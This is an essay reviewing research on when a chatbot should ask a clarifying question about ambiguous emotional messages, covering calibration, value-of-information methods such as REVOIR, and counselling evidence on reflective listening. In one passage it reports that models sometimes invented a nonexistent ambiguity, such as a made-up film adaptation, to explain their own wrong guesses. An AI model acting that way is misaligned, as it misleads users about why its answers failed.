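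They tested the argument on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. People can disagree a great deal about this. For example, they split almost evenly between yes, no and neither when asked whether a woman making a design on a loom is sewing. On one part of the dataset, an "oracle" that matched people's judgments perfectly, because it reported the 100 people's shares, had the highest expected calibration error of the three models tested, at 0.25. A version of RoBERTa trained for the task had an error of 0.14, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.03.

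Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the readers' shares for each text separately. Their main measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

The confident model in the worked example is 0.38 from the readers. On ChaosNLI, the oracle scores 0, and temperature scaling improved RoBERTa's score only from 0.26 to 0.22. It left fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that matched the readers almost perfectly. This was close to a best case for temperature scaling because the researchers chose the temperature on the test data.

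The argument is sound, but the majority label is more at fault than the calibration formula. If researchers instead score each prediction against one reader picked at random, a model that assigns 0.6 to an emotion when 60% of readers chose it will be right 60% of the time, and its calibration error will be close to zero. However, a model could also come out well calibrated by always reporting the overall share of each emotion, regardless of what the message says. Comparing the model's probabilities with the readers' labels separately for each text prevents this.

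The drawback is that each text needs many readers. If 60% of all possible readers would call a message amused, the share in a panel of five will differ from that figure by about 17 percentage points on average. Most emotion datasets, including GoEmotions, have at most five readers per text, so chance differences between panels inflate all the divergences in the table above.

### Matching readers and being right about the writer

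A model may correctly predict what share of readers mark each emotion, yet not distinguish disagreement between readers from a mixed feeling seen by one reader. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) points out that the same vote shares can arise in different ways. Suppose three people read the applicant's message, and amusement gets two marks and disappointment gets one. Two readers may have marked only amusement and the third only disappointment. They then have rival interpretations, and a question could help. Alternatively, one reader may have marked both emotions, another only amusement, and the third nothing. The reader who marked both sees a single mixed feeling, a person laughing off something that hurt, and a reply can acknowledge both parts without asking which is real.

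Öhman and colleagues found both patterns in real annotations. Two people labelling passages from *The Old Man and the Sea* often disagreed, one choosing fear and the other anticipation, but neither tended to choose both for the same passage. They did tend to choose anger and disgust together, one of them especially. Some of the apparent disagreement in the study came from unlabelled passages. A third annotator had labelled only 184 of the 1,677, and that person's agreement with the others rose about fivefold when the researchers compared only those 184. In GoEmotions, raters could also mark a comment as too unclear to label, and some did so for up to 12.6% of their comments while others never did. Vote shares alone don't show which emotions a rater chose together, which passages a rater left unlabelled, or how often each rater marked comments as unclear.

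A more serious problem is that readers are often wrong about what the writer feels, as the comparisons with writers' own labels showed. Suppose the applicant was disappointed. The model that gave amusement, annoyance and neutral probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0 from the five readers, but it gave disappointment no probability. Its Brier score against the applicant's own answer would be 1.44. The confident model would score worse, at 1.96, so being less certain helps, but both models are badly wrong.

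Agreement among models is no better as evidence of what a user feels. The five language models that Li and colleagues tested generally agreed with one another more than human readers did, yet their labels often differed from the authors'. A model that gives the same reading ten times out of ten is consistent, but the user may still have meant something else.

Ordinary calibration is the right test here. Whether the applicant was joking is a fact about one person, and other people's votes do not settle it. If a company collects 100 messages that its model gave a 70% chance of being jokes, about 70 of the writers should say they were joking. The objection from Baan and colleagues does not apply, because each message has one answer and the writer can supply it.

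Speakers' reports of their own feelings are scarce, and they depend on how researchers collect them. El-Tawil and colleagues compared the MuSE monologues, whose speakers rated their feelings straight after talking, with IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations whose speakers rated themselves after watching the recordings. Agreement between speakers and observers about how positive the speaker felt was 0.30 in MuSE and 0.78 in IEMOCAP. People watching themselves on video may be judging partly as observers do, and acted emotion is easier to see. Extra training on the IEMOCAP self-reports barely helped one of the text models on MuSE, and the audio model's score for predicting positive and negative feeling there fell from 0.26 to 0.04. A company that wants to predict how its users feel would probably have to collect reports from those users.

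### Which uncertainty a question can settle

High entropy shows that a model is uncertain but doesn't identify the cause. The user's meaning may be ambiguous, or it may be clear but the model lacks a fact needed for the answer. Researchers often call these *aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty, respectively. Only the first calls for a clarifying question, because the user knows what they meant but usually can't supply the missing fact.

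*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) introduces IntentSim, a method that measures uncertainty about what a user means separately from uncertainty about the answer. The model writes a clarifying question about the user's request, then answers it ten times as the user. A second model groups the answers by meaning, and the entropy of the groups is the score. In one example, a user asks how many Grammy awards Whitney Houston has. The clarifying question is whether the user means awards or nominations, and four of the five sampled answers shown are for awards, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. Uncertainty about the actual number does not affect the score, since none of the simulated answers mentions it.

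The gains were modest. The researchers tested how well several methods identified the requests where a clarifying question would help, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. IntentSim scored between 0.50 and 0.63 and was the best method in four of six settings. When GPT-3 answered factual questions and could ask for clarification on 30% of them, IntentSim captured 49% of the improvement available from asking about all of them. Sampling the model's answers and measuring their entropy captured the same share. The tests used GPT-3 and Llama 2, which are several generations old, and a newer model would probably simulate users better.

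*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* describes a related method, *belief-augmented generation*. The model samples ten replies to the user's question, reads them all instead of reducing the uncertainty to a single score, and then decides whether to answer, ask for clarification or say that it doesn't know. If some replies are about the football World Cup and others about the rugby one, the model should ask which one the user meant. If all the replies are about the same film but name different actors, the model is probably guessing and should say that it doesn't know.

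Without this method, the six models asked for clarification or abstained on only 3% of questions. With it, and with the best prompt for each model, accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points. Part of that gain came from skipping hard questions, because the researchers left out those on which a model abstained. The models were much worse at telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Between 55% and 64% of the questions they chose to clarify were ambiguous, compared with 52% to 55% of those they answered directly. Models sometimes invented an ambiguity, such as a nonexistent film adaptation, to explain their own wrong guesses.

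The same distinction applies to the applicant. If a model's sampled replies are divided between banter and comfort, the applicant can say which they want. If the replies all offer help with a new application but differ on how soon the employer will accept one, the applicant probably doesn't know either, and the model should look it up or admit that it isn't sure. A model may also be unsure of a message's tone because it doesn't know how a particular group of friends uses "lol". That is a gap in the model's knowledge, but the user can still fill it. The practical test for asking is therefore whether the user's answer would reduce the uncertainty, whatever its source.

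Both methods were built for factual questions and similar tasks, and tests on those tasks would not reveal some of the ways they could fail on emotional messages. IntentSim depends on the question the model writes. If that question is whether the user wants to vent or look at next steps, none of the simulated answers will mention suicide. Entropy also doesn't reflect how much each reading matters. A message that is equally likely to be amused or mildly annoyed has an entropy of 1 bit. One with a 98% chance of being harmless and a 2% chance of being suicidal has an entropy of 0.14 bits, so a system that asked only about its most uncertain messages would ask about the first message and not the second.

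## Weighing the replies: what a question is worth

The best reply depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as how likely it is. If a model estimates a 2% chance that a user has suicidal thoughts, the choice is between a small chance of a terrible mistake and a large chance of a mildly annoying one. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, gives each combination of reply and reading a *loss*, a number for how badly things turn out for the user. The *expected loss* of a reply is the average of its losses, weighted by the probability of each reading, and the best reply is the one with the lowest expected loss.

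The table gives invented losses for four of the six replies to the rejected applicant.

| Reply | Joke | Low mood | Suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light reply | 0 | 4 | 100 |
| Tentative reflection | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Direct question, then a fitting reply | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Crisis reply | 6 | 5 | 10 |

A loss of 1 is roughly the harm of being a little too solemn with someone who was joking. For a suicidal user, the crisis reply has a loss of 10 because the model still hasn't found out whether they are safe tonight. The question has a loss of 15 for that user because it delays help by a turn and they may deny everything. The unit is arbitrary, since multiplying every loss by ten leaves the ranking of replies unchanged. Adding the same amount to every loss in one column also preserves the ranking, so only the differences in loss between replies to the same user matter.

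### The best reply at each level of risk

Suppose the chance of low mood is 20%, and let *r* be the chance of suicidal thoughts. The chance of a joke is then 0.8 − *r*, and the expected losses are:

- Light reply: 0 × (0.8 − *r*) + 4 × 0.2 + 100*r* = 0.8 + 100*r*
- Tentative reflection: 1 × (0.8 − *r*) + 1 × 0.2 + 40*r* = 1 + 39*r*
- Direct question: 3 × (0.8 − *r*) + 2 × 0.2 + 15*r* = 2.8 + 12*r*
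- Crisis reply: 6 × (0.8 − *r*) + 5 × 0.2 + 10*r* = 5.8 + 4*r*

The model should switch from one reply to the next where their expected losses are equal. For the reflection and the question, that means

1 + 39*r* = 2.8 + 12*r*, so 27*r* = 1.8 and *r* ≈ 0.067.

The same algebra for the other pairs shows that the light reply is best when the risk is below about 0.3%, the reflection from there to 6.7%, the question from 6.7% to 37.5%, and the crisis reply above 37.5%. The table shows the expected losses at four levels of risk, with the lowest in bold.

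| Chance of suicidal thoughts | Light reply | Reflection | Question | Crisis reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **0.9** | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| 2% | 2.8 | **1.8** | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 10.8 | 4.9 | **4.0** | 6.2 |
| 50% | 50.8 | 20.5 | 8.8 | **7.8** |

The light reply is best only when the risk is below about one in 300. A model that samples its own readings ten or forty times cannot measure a risk that small, so it needs another reason to joke back, such as the user having bantered about every rejection so far. The detector described earlier raised the estimated risk to about 12%, which would justify a question but not the crisis reply.

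Changing a single loss can move these thresholds a lot. If the loss from asking a joking user about suicide is 1.5 instead of 3, the question's expected loss becomes 1.6 + 13.5*r*, and the question becomes a better choice than the reflection at 2.4% instead of 6.7%. If the loss is 6, the same as for the crisis reply, the question's expected loss is 5.2 + 9*r* and it is never the best choice. The model should then switch directly from the reflection to the crisis reply at about 13.7%. How much a question bothers someone who didn't need it is therefore one of the most important facts to establish.

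### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is how much better the model can expect to do once it has the answer to a question. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces the concept to work by Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa around 1960. In terms of losses,

value of a question = lowest expected loss now − average of the lowest expected losses after each possible answer.

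Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the same definition for AI assistants, with gains in place of losses, and then subtract a penalty for asking. The assistant asks the question with the highest net value, or acts at once if no net value is above zero.

If the chance of suicidal thoughts is 10%, the model's best reply without asking is the reflection, with an expected loss of 4.9. If the model could learn the true reading at no loss to the user, it would joke with the user who is joking (a loss of 0), reflect the disappointment of the user in a low mood (1) and give the suicidal user the crisis reply (10), for an expected loss of 1.2. The information is therefore worth 4.9 − 1.2 = 3.7. Asking the direct question adds 3, 1 and 5 to these losses, an average of 2.8 when weighted by probability. Its net value is 0.9, so the model should ask. At a 2% risk, the information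 is worth only 1.4 and asking adds 2.6, so the model should not ask.

An answer can also reduce the model's uncertainty and still be worth nothing. Suppose the model starts with a risk estimate of 2% and asks "You okay?" A flat answer, which has a 25% chance, would raise the estimate to 5%, and a cheerful one, which has a 75% chance, would lower it to 1%. The probability of low mood stays at 20% in both cases. The reflection is the best reply to either answer, so the average expected loss after asking is 0.25 × 2.95 + 0.75 × 1.39 = 1.78, the same as before.

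*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general argument that information helps only by letting a model switch to a better reply. The model's updated probabilities, averaged over the possible answers according to how likely each is, equal its current ones. So if it would give the same reply whatever the user said, asking leaves its expected result unchanged. If asking has no downside of its own and the model can choose from the same replies before and after, the answer can't make its expected result worse.

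Many systems instead choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove. *CLAIM* (2026), for example, groups several language models' answers to a request by meaning and measures the entropy across the groups. It repeats this with a simulated answer to each candidate question and picks the question that lowers entropy most. Under such a rule, a system would ask whether a user is amused or mildly annoyed rather than check a 2% chance that a joke expresses suicidal thoughts. Yet if one short reply suits both amusement and annoyance, the answer to the first question is worth nothing, while the answer to the second is worth about 1.6 with the losses above.

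A fixed confidence threshold has a similar fault, because it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. In one setting, their method averaged 14.1 points, compared with 11.5 for the best confidence threshold they could find. Across all their tasks and cost settings, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which have both been superseded, but using a newer model wouldn't make a fixed threshold adjust to the stakes.

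### REVOIR: deciding between asking and acting

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turned the calculation into a program called REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), published in September 2026. It needs no extra training and runs on an existing language model. One of its test questions was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story filmed several times. In the question-answering version, REVOIR works as follows:

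1. The model proposes five things the user might mean, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. It rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation, and the program converts the ratings into probabilities.
2. The model drafts an answer and estimates how well it would serve the user under each of the five meanings. The average, weighted by probability, is the value of acting now.
3. The model writes five candidate questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each meaning, updates the probabilities, drafts the answer it would then give and rates that answer.
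4. The program subtracts the cost of asking and replying. If the best question is still worth more than acting now, it asks. Otherwise it answers.

If the user can correct a wrong answer, the value of answering also includes what the model would gain from the correction. Earlier methods generally treated the assistant's answer as the end of the conversation.

The researchers compared REVOIR with a version that values questions by information gain, a rule that asks until entropy falls below a threshold, and ReAct, a standard prompt that tells a model to reason before acting. REVOIR and the information-gain version had the same word limits. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small, old model, on ambiguous factual questions. Correctness runs from 0 to 1.

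| Method | Questions when the answer is final | Correctness | Questions plus corrections when the user can correct | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.55 | 2.4 + 1.2 | 0.57 |
| Information gain | 8.2 | 0.53 | 7.8 + 1.5 | 0.56 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.52 | 9.9 + 2.0 | 0.54 |
| ReAct prompt | 3.8 | 0.54 | 4.5 + 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Answer without asking | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |

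The gains in correctness are small. The ReAct prompt came within 0.01 of REVOIR in both settings, and even a model that was given the right answer and paraphrased it scored only 0.62. REVOIR mostly improved on information gain by asking fewer questions. With GPT-5.4-mini and a final answer, information gain and the entropy threshold came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

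The second task was planning meals in a simulated kitchen for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly as many as a policy of always asking, with about an eleventh of the questions.

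Most important for the applicant, the last columns of the table show that REVOIR asked fewer than half as many questions, and did slightly better, when users could correct a wrong answer. A correction gave it the same information as a question would have, and often the first answer needed no correction. None of the other methods that asked questions made this adjustment. The information-gain version asked almost as many as it did without corrections, the ReAct prompt slightly more, and the entropy threshold more than twice as many. Relying on corrections is sensible for much of what a chatbot does. If a user doesn't say whether a cover letter should be formal or friendly, the model can write a formal one and let the user ask for a friendlier version.

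The same reasoning would favour joking back at the applicant if the applicant could be relied on to object. The light reply's loss of 100 assumes that a suicidal user would not object. If such a user always objected, and the loss fell to 15, the light reply would beat the direct question at any risk up to 67%, compared with 2.3% without corrections.

### Where the assumptions fail for feelings

REVOIR was tested with simulated users whose instructions included the sentence "You know exactly what you meant." They corrected any answer that missed that meaning, within the limit on clarifications. People appear to be more forgiving, even on factual questions. Nine volunteers read some of the conversations and judged the answers as if they had asked the question. They accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected. Most of those ten looked satisfactory but conflicted with the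 intended meaning.

REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the probability of the most likely meaning, so the estimate rises as the meaning becomes less certain. This could be backwards for the applicant, because a writer who hides a feeling behind "lol" makes the message harder to read and is also less likely to correct a cheerful reply.

Users may also deny what they feel. The researchers tested REVOIR with an inattentive user who randomly gave answers like "I don't remember exactly", and it performed well. Denial is harder to handle than random vagueness, because a suicidal user who says "no lol" sounds just like a joking one. Suppose the risk is 10% and half of suicidal users deny it when asked, a figure invented for the example. Out of 100 users, 5 who are suicidal and the 90 who aren't all say no, so the risk after a "no" is still 5 in 95, or 5.3%. That is far above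 the level at which the light reply is best, so a model that went back to banter would be making the mistake the question was meant to prevent.

Some users don't know what they feel until someone puts it into words. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about vague criteria such as the "originality" of an essay: people may discover what they mean only when they see an interpretation applied. The applicant might not realise that the rejection hurt until they read "it sounds as if this one really stung". A calculation that assumes the user's meaning is already fixed leaves out this benefit of the reflection.

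Another assumption is that a question changes only the information the model has. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' proof that free information can't hurt explicitly requires each possible reply to be as good after the question as before. But a joke that would have worked as a first reply may fall flat after a question about suicide. The factual test also penalized messages only for their length, and with the lowest limits used, the assistant could write up to 100 words without penalty. The 14-word direct question to the applicant would therefore carry no penalty.

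REVOIR looks only one question ahead, which the paper acknowledges is short-sighted. It would undervalue a gentle opening question that reveals little by itself but makes the user willing to answer a harder one later.

### What questions cost the people who answer them

How people react to questions from an AI system is the best available evidence for the losses in the question's row. In ordinary tasks they seem to mind very little. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation. That half rated its understanding of what mattered to them at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 in the group that got no questions. They were also more satisfied, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort.

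People who had answered questions checked the recommendations less carefully. They spent 55 seconds reading each response, compared with 81 for people who hadn't been asked any. Some recommendations contained a planted mistake, such as a lock that would take two weeks to install when the user needed it within one. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of these unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They accepted 60% when the mistake was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about and 43% when it was elsewhere. Their responses also followed the preferences they had just given, so the experiment can't show whether the questions or the better fit made them less careful.

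If the same thing happens with feelings, asking a question makes the user less likely to correct a later misreading. The applicant who answered "vent, I guess" may assume the model now understands and let a wrong reply pass. A model that has asked a question shouldn't count on the user to catch its next mistake.

Repeated questions tire people, especially when the questions don't seem to help. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), people answered yes-or-no questions from a shopping system trying to identify a product they had just read about. When the system replaced their wrong answers with the right ones, they answered an average of 11 questions per product, and 14% said they stopped because they were tired. When the system used their answers as given, it needed an average of 21 questions, and 34% stopped because they were tired and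 22% because the questions were irrelevant. Between 12% and 17% of answers were wrong and about another 10% were "not sure", even though participants had read the product description minutes earlier. People asked about their own mood have no such description to rely on when they answer.

Better questions reduce the burden on the user. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask questions whose answers would most improve the image it would generate. Seventy-six people then tried to reproduce a photograph with its help, and could stop answering whenever they liked. They answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained model and 4.9 from the untrained one, finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, and got images closer to the photograph. But the trained model's questions were about 21 words longer,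 so the number of questions alone understates the effort each one took.

None of these participants had to disclose anything painful. People who ask sensitive questions tend to expect a worse reaction than they get. In five experiments with 1,427 people, Hart, VanEpps and Schweitzer (2021), in *The (better than expected) consequences of asking sensitive questions*, found that people avoided such questions because they feared causing discomfort and making a bad impression. Yet someone who asked "How much is your salary?" made about as good an impression as someone who asked "How do you get to work?" This held for friends and strangers, in person and by computer. If developers also overestimate the harm of asking, the true loss for the joking user may be nearer 1.5 than 3, and models should ask at lower levels of risk. But the askers were people, asking about salary is different from asking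 about suicide, and a person can think well of someone whose question made them uncomfortable.

Questions about mood make some people uncomfortable. *Assessing social recovery of vulnerable youth in global mental health settings*, a small pilot study in Malaysia, interviewed young people after they had answered questions about their mental health and daily lives. One compared being asked how they spent the day to being questioned by the police. Another felt nervous because the interviewer seemed to be in authority, and two were reminded of painful memories. All of them still found the assessment at least acceptable. A chatbot may seem less like an authority, but it can seem mechanical. In *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025), some users of a chatbot that administers a depression questionnaire reported feeling cared for, and some complained of formulaic, repetitive replies. The way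 a model asks probably affects how uncomfortable people feel as much as the topic does.

The evidence suggests that one relevant question is a small burden on most users, and that irrelevant or repeated questions are a larger one. The most important unknown here is how much of a burden an unexpected question about suicide is to someone who was joking with a chatbot. A company could measure this by asking users afterwards.

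### Whether harm can have a number

Many people will object that nobody can score the harm of missing a suicidal user at 100 and of annoying someone who was joking at 3. Even specialists who accept the definition of value of information doubt that it can be used in practice. *Information Systems in Management Science* calls applying it to real situations "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and that was about business decisions, whose outcomes can at least be measured in money.

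The usual reply is that any policy implies some losses, whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose a company sends the crisis reply to every user with a 12% chance of suicidal thoughts. With the other losses as above, the crisis reply has an expected loss of 6.28 and the direct question has an expected loss of 2.44 + 0.12*x*, where *x* is the question's loss for a suicidal user. The company's policy is right only if *x* is more than 32, which would mean that asking first does a suicidal user over three times as much harm as the crisis reply. The calculation exposes this assumption, which few people would defend.

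A model has to weigh the harm of failing to respond to a suicidal user against the annoyance of unnecessary questions. If that failure were infinitely bad, no amount of annoyance could outweigh it, and the model would have to check on everyone whose risk was above zero, including a user who wrote "lol ok" about a burnt cake.

This reply has limits. A policy may be inconsistent, so that no single set of losses justifies all of it, and the losses it implies may not reflect anyone's actual judgment. Some losses also occur outside the conversation, as when a user who found a question intrusive hides their feelings the next time. These belong in the table but are hard to observe.

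Some of the numbers can come from users instead of developers. For *Providing personal information to the benefit of others*, 211 students rated 20 personal questions on how hard they had to think and how uncomfortable they felt when answering. Similar ratings could rank the ways of asking the applicant about suicide, but how much discomfort is worth accepting to find one person in danger would remain a moral judgement. Developers can test how much that judgement affects the choice of reply by varying each loss over the range that reasonable people would defend. At a 2% risk, for example, the reflection is better than the direct question unless the loss from asking a joking user is below about 1.4, so people who put that loss anywhere from 1.5 to 6 can agree on the reply.

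## Committing to a guess the user can correct

At a 2% risk, the tentative reflection was the best reply to the applicant, partly because a wrong guess about someone who was joking had an invented loss of only 1. Counsellors have deliberately used such guesses for decades, and their training materials are also based on the assumption that a wrong guess does little harm. Research on real sessions only partly supports that assumption.

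### How counsellors guess

Motivational interviewing is a counselling style from the 1980s, first used with people who had addictions. The counsellor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. Much of the work is *reflective listening*, in which the counsellor says what they think the client means or feels, and the client confirms or corrects it.

SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a manual from the US government's agency for substance abuse and mental health, breaks guessing a client's meaning into steps. Suppose a client says, "I drink because I am lonely." The counsellor thinks of several things "lonely" could mean, such as the loss of a spouse or trouble making friends, and compares them with what the client has said so far. The counsellor then picks the most likely meaning and says, "You drink because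 it is hard for you to make friends." If the client continues and adds detail, the guess was probably right. If not, the counsellor uses the response to make another guess.

The guess is phrased as a statement rather than a question. CSH's *Effective Communication Techniques to Support Motivational Interviewing* (2013), a short training handout, gives the reason that questions "distance the speaker from his or her experience". Training notes from the UNC School of Medicine add that a question can make clients defensive, or make them wonder whether they ought to feel as they do. Neither source cites an experiment. *The Effects of Measuring Emotion* offers a possible mechanism: having to stop and assess a feeling to report it may interrupt the feeling. But people also have to assess a feeling to judge whether someone else's statement about it is right, so this doesn't clearly favour statements.

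The better argument for stating a guess rather than asking may be that it demands less of the user. The applicant can ignore "that one stung" and ask about the next job, but ignoring a question is more awkward.

Counsellors distinguish simple reflections, which repeat or rephrase what the client said and add little meaning, from complex ones, which express a meaning or feeling the client has not stated. Naming an emotion doesn't by itself make a reflection complex. In an example from the coding guide in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026), a client complains about someone's third speeding ticket and says "I could just kill her". The guide classes the reply "You're furious about this" as simple because the anger was already obvious.

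| Kind of reflection | A sample reply to the applicant |
|---|---|
| Simple | "You don't see any point in trying anymore." |
| Complex, naming a feeling | "You put a lot into that application, and the rejection hurt." |
| Complex, double-sided | "You can laugh about it, and it still hurt." |

The simple reflection can hardly be wrong, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because "trying" still has no object. In writing, it could also read as agreement. The double-sided version suits someone who is laughing off something painful. Unlike a hedge, which leaves open which half is true, it commits to both.

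### Whether a wrong guess does harm

Resnicow and McMaster (2012), in *Motivational Interviewing*, write that clients who correct an inaccurate reflection may clarify their own thoughts and move the conversation forward. Counsellors call this a "productive miss" or a "foul tip". According to the UNC notes, a client who disagrees can similarly be expected to keep talking and clarify whatever needs correcting. Both sources report clinical experience, and neither cites a study of how often clients respond this way.

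Clients do sometimes disagree with a therapist's account of their experience. Horvath, Watkins and colleagues (2013), in *Active retreating*, found 70 such disagreements in 15 recorded sessions of emotion-focused therapy, or about 4.7 per session. But they could count only the disagreements they detected, so the figure doesn't show how many wrong guesses clients left uncorrected.

Many users may leave a wrong guess uncorrected. *Talking about chronic pain*, a study of pain clinic consultations, notes that people often avoid voicing disagreement because it feels too confrontational, and that pauses and hesitations are better signs of disagreement. According to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Addressing Resistance*, clients with depression or anxiety are especially likely to hide disagreement from their therapists. If so, the applicant who is low or suicidal is less likely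 to correct a bad guess than the one who was joking.

A correct guess can also annoy the user. *Managing Distress Over Time in Psychotherapy* analyses a session in which a client reacts badly to an interpretation. The therapist waits, then asks whether the client feels pressured. The client says no and complains that the interpretation was obviously true. An assistant risks the same response if it writes "It sounds as if you're disappointed" to someone who has just reported a rejection.

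Other researchers have coded what clients say immediately after each kind of remark. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation* covers 109 sessions with heart patients. Patients spoke in favour of quitting 76% of the time after a reflection that pointed towards quitting, and 66% of the time after a question that did. They defended smoking 58% of the time after a reflection that pointed towards continuing to smoke. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, on patients with schizophrenia, and *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability* found much the same pattern.

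Some of this is surely because counsellors reflect what clients have just said, and clients then keep talking about the same thing. None of the three analyses coded whether a reflection was accurate. Still, if reflections do influence what clients say next, a client may go along with a wrong one instead of correcting it. "You don't see any point in trying anymore" could prompt the applicant to list more reasons for giving up.

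The studies that do measure accuracy look at whole sessions. In *Therapists' empathic accuracy toward their clients' emotions*, Atzil-Slonim and colleagues compared 62 therapists' judgments of their clients' emotions with the 93 clients' own ratings. The therapists tracked changes in their clients' feelings fairly well, but tended to overestimate negative emotions and underestimate positive ones. When therapists misjudged positive emotions, clients reported more symptoms at the next session. *Is empathic accuracy enough?*, a study of 81 clients and 50 therapists, found that clients rated sessions more highly when therapists judged their negative emotions accurately, but found no such link for positive emotions.

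Both results suggest that accuracy matters, but neither shows that a wrong guess caused harm. Clients who are getting worse may be harder to read. The therapists rated their clients on a form, so they could have misjudged a client without voicing the mistake. A proper test would ask clients after each reflection whether it was right, then compare how they responded to accurate and inaccurate ones. Without such a test, the "productive miss" is a plausible account of clients who are willing to object, but a loss of 1 is probably too low for those who aren't.

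### How often doctors let a hint pass

An assistant can also choose to say nothing about the feeling, and research on medical consultations shows how common this is. Many researchers use the Verona Coding Definitions of Emotional Sequences (VR-CoDES), which define a *cue* as a hint that suggests an unpleasant emotion without making it clear, and a *concern* as an explicit statement of a current or recent unpleasant emotion. *Concerns voiced by patients and GPs' responses during psychosocial visits* gives "I cannot stand it anymore" as a cue and "I feel very anxious" as a concern. The seven types of cue include vague words for a feeling, metaphors and other ambiguous phrases, and remarks about poor sleep or appetite. "No point trying anymore" would count as a cue, and "I feel hopeless" as a concern.

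Coders then classify the doctor's response by whether it refers explicitly to the cue or concern and whether it gives the patient room to say more. "Oh don't be silly" closes the subject. An inviting silence leaves room without mentioning the feeling. Of the sample replies to the applicant, "Ha, their loss" would probably count as reducing space. The crisis reply might too, because it gives advice without inviting the user to say more. The tentative reflection refers to the feeling and leaves room.

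*A study of patient clues and physician responses in primary care* (Levinson et al., 2000), an older American paper, used similar categories to analyse recordings of 116 visits, half of them to surgeons. Patients gave at least one clue to their feelings or personal lives in just over half the visits. Doctors mostly missed the chance to acknowledge patients' feelings. According to ScienceBlog's report, some made inappropriate jokes or changed the subject.

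The table lists those results alongside three studies that used VR-CoDES. *Patient Expression of Emotions and Neurologist Responses in First Multiple Sclerosis Consultations* covers neurologists, *Addressing colon cancer patients' needs during follow-up consultations at the outpatient clinic* covers hospital follow-up, and *The use of supportive communication when responding to older people's emotional distress* covers nursing staff who visit people at home.

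| Setting | What the researchers counted | Responses that made room for the feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care, United States | Patients' emotional clues | 21% |
| Surgery, United States | Patients' emotional clues | 38% |
| Multiple sclerosis, first visit | 492 cues | 42% |
| Multiple sclerosis, first visit | 45 concerns | 24% |
| Colon cancer follow-up | 464 cues and concerns | 54% |
| Home care for older people | 638 responses to distress | 48% |

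In home care, another 32% of responses dealt with the content of the remark but not the emotion, and 20% ignored it. The American rows use different rules for counting "positive" responses, so small differences between settings mean little.

The neurologists gave patients less room to discuss concerns they stated explicitly than concerns they hinted at. With only 45 concerns, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the finding suggests that doctors sometimes pass over feelings they have noticed. Some may do so because they have a medical agenda to get through. *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, a review of research on consultations, describes Danish check-ups in which most doctors responded minimally to patients' emotional concerns and moved on. A chatbot focused on a cover letter could also pass over an applicant's feelings, even if it had read them correctly.

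Levinson and colleagues found that visits tended to be longer when doctors missed opportunities to respond to patients' feelings, even though doctors may pass over feelings to save time. This may be because patients bring the matter up again, but longer visits also give doctors more opportunities to miss.

These figures record how staff replied but not whether the replies helped patients, and some patients who drop a hint would rather not explore it. The coding can also misjudge a good reply. *Communication quality between parents and siblings of children with chronic disorders* (2025) describes warm, exploring replies from parents that VR-CoDES classed as reducing space. Even so, a model that only matched the staff would ignore or close down about half of the hints it received.

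### Imagining another person's view, or asking for it

A counsellor forms a reflection partly by imagining how things look to the client. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, tested whether imagining someone else's point of view helps people judge it more accurately. About 68% of survey respondents expected it to. But across 24 experiments, which included reading emotions from faces and predicting a partner's preferences, accuracy did not consistently improve and fell slightly overall.

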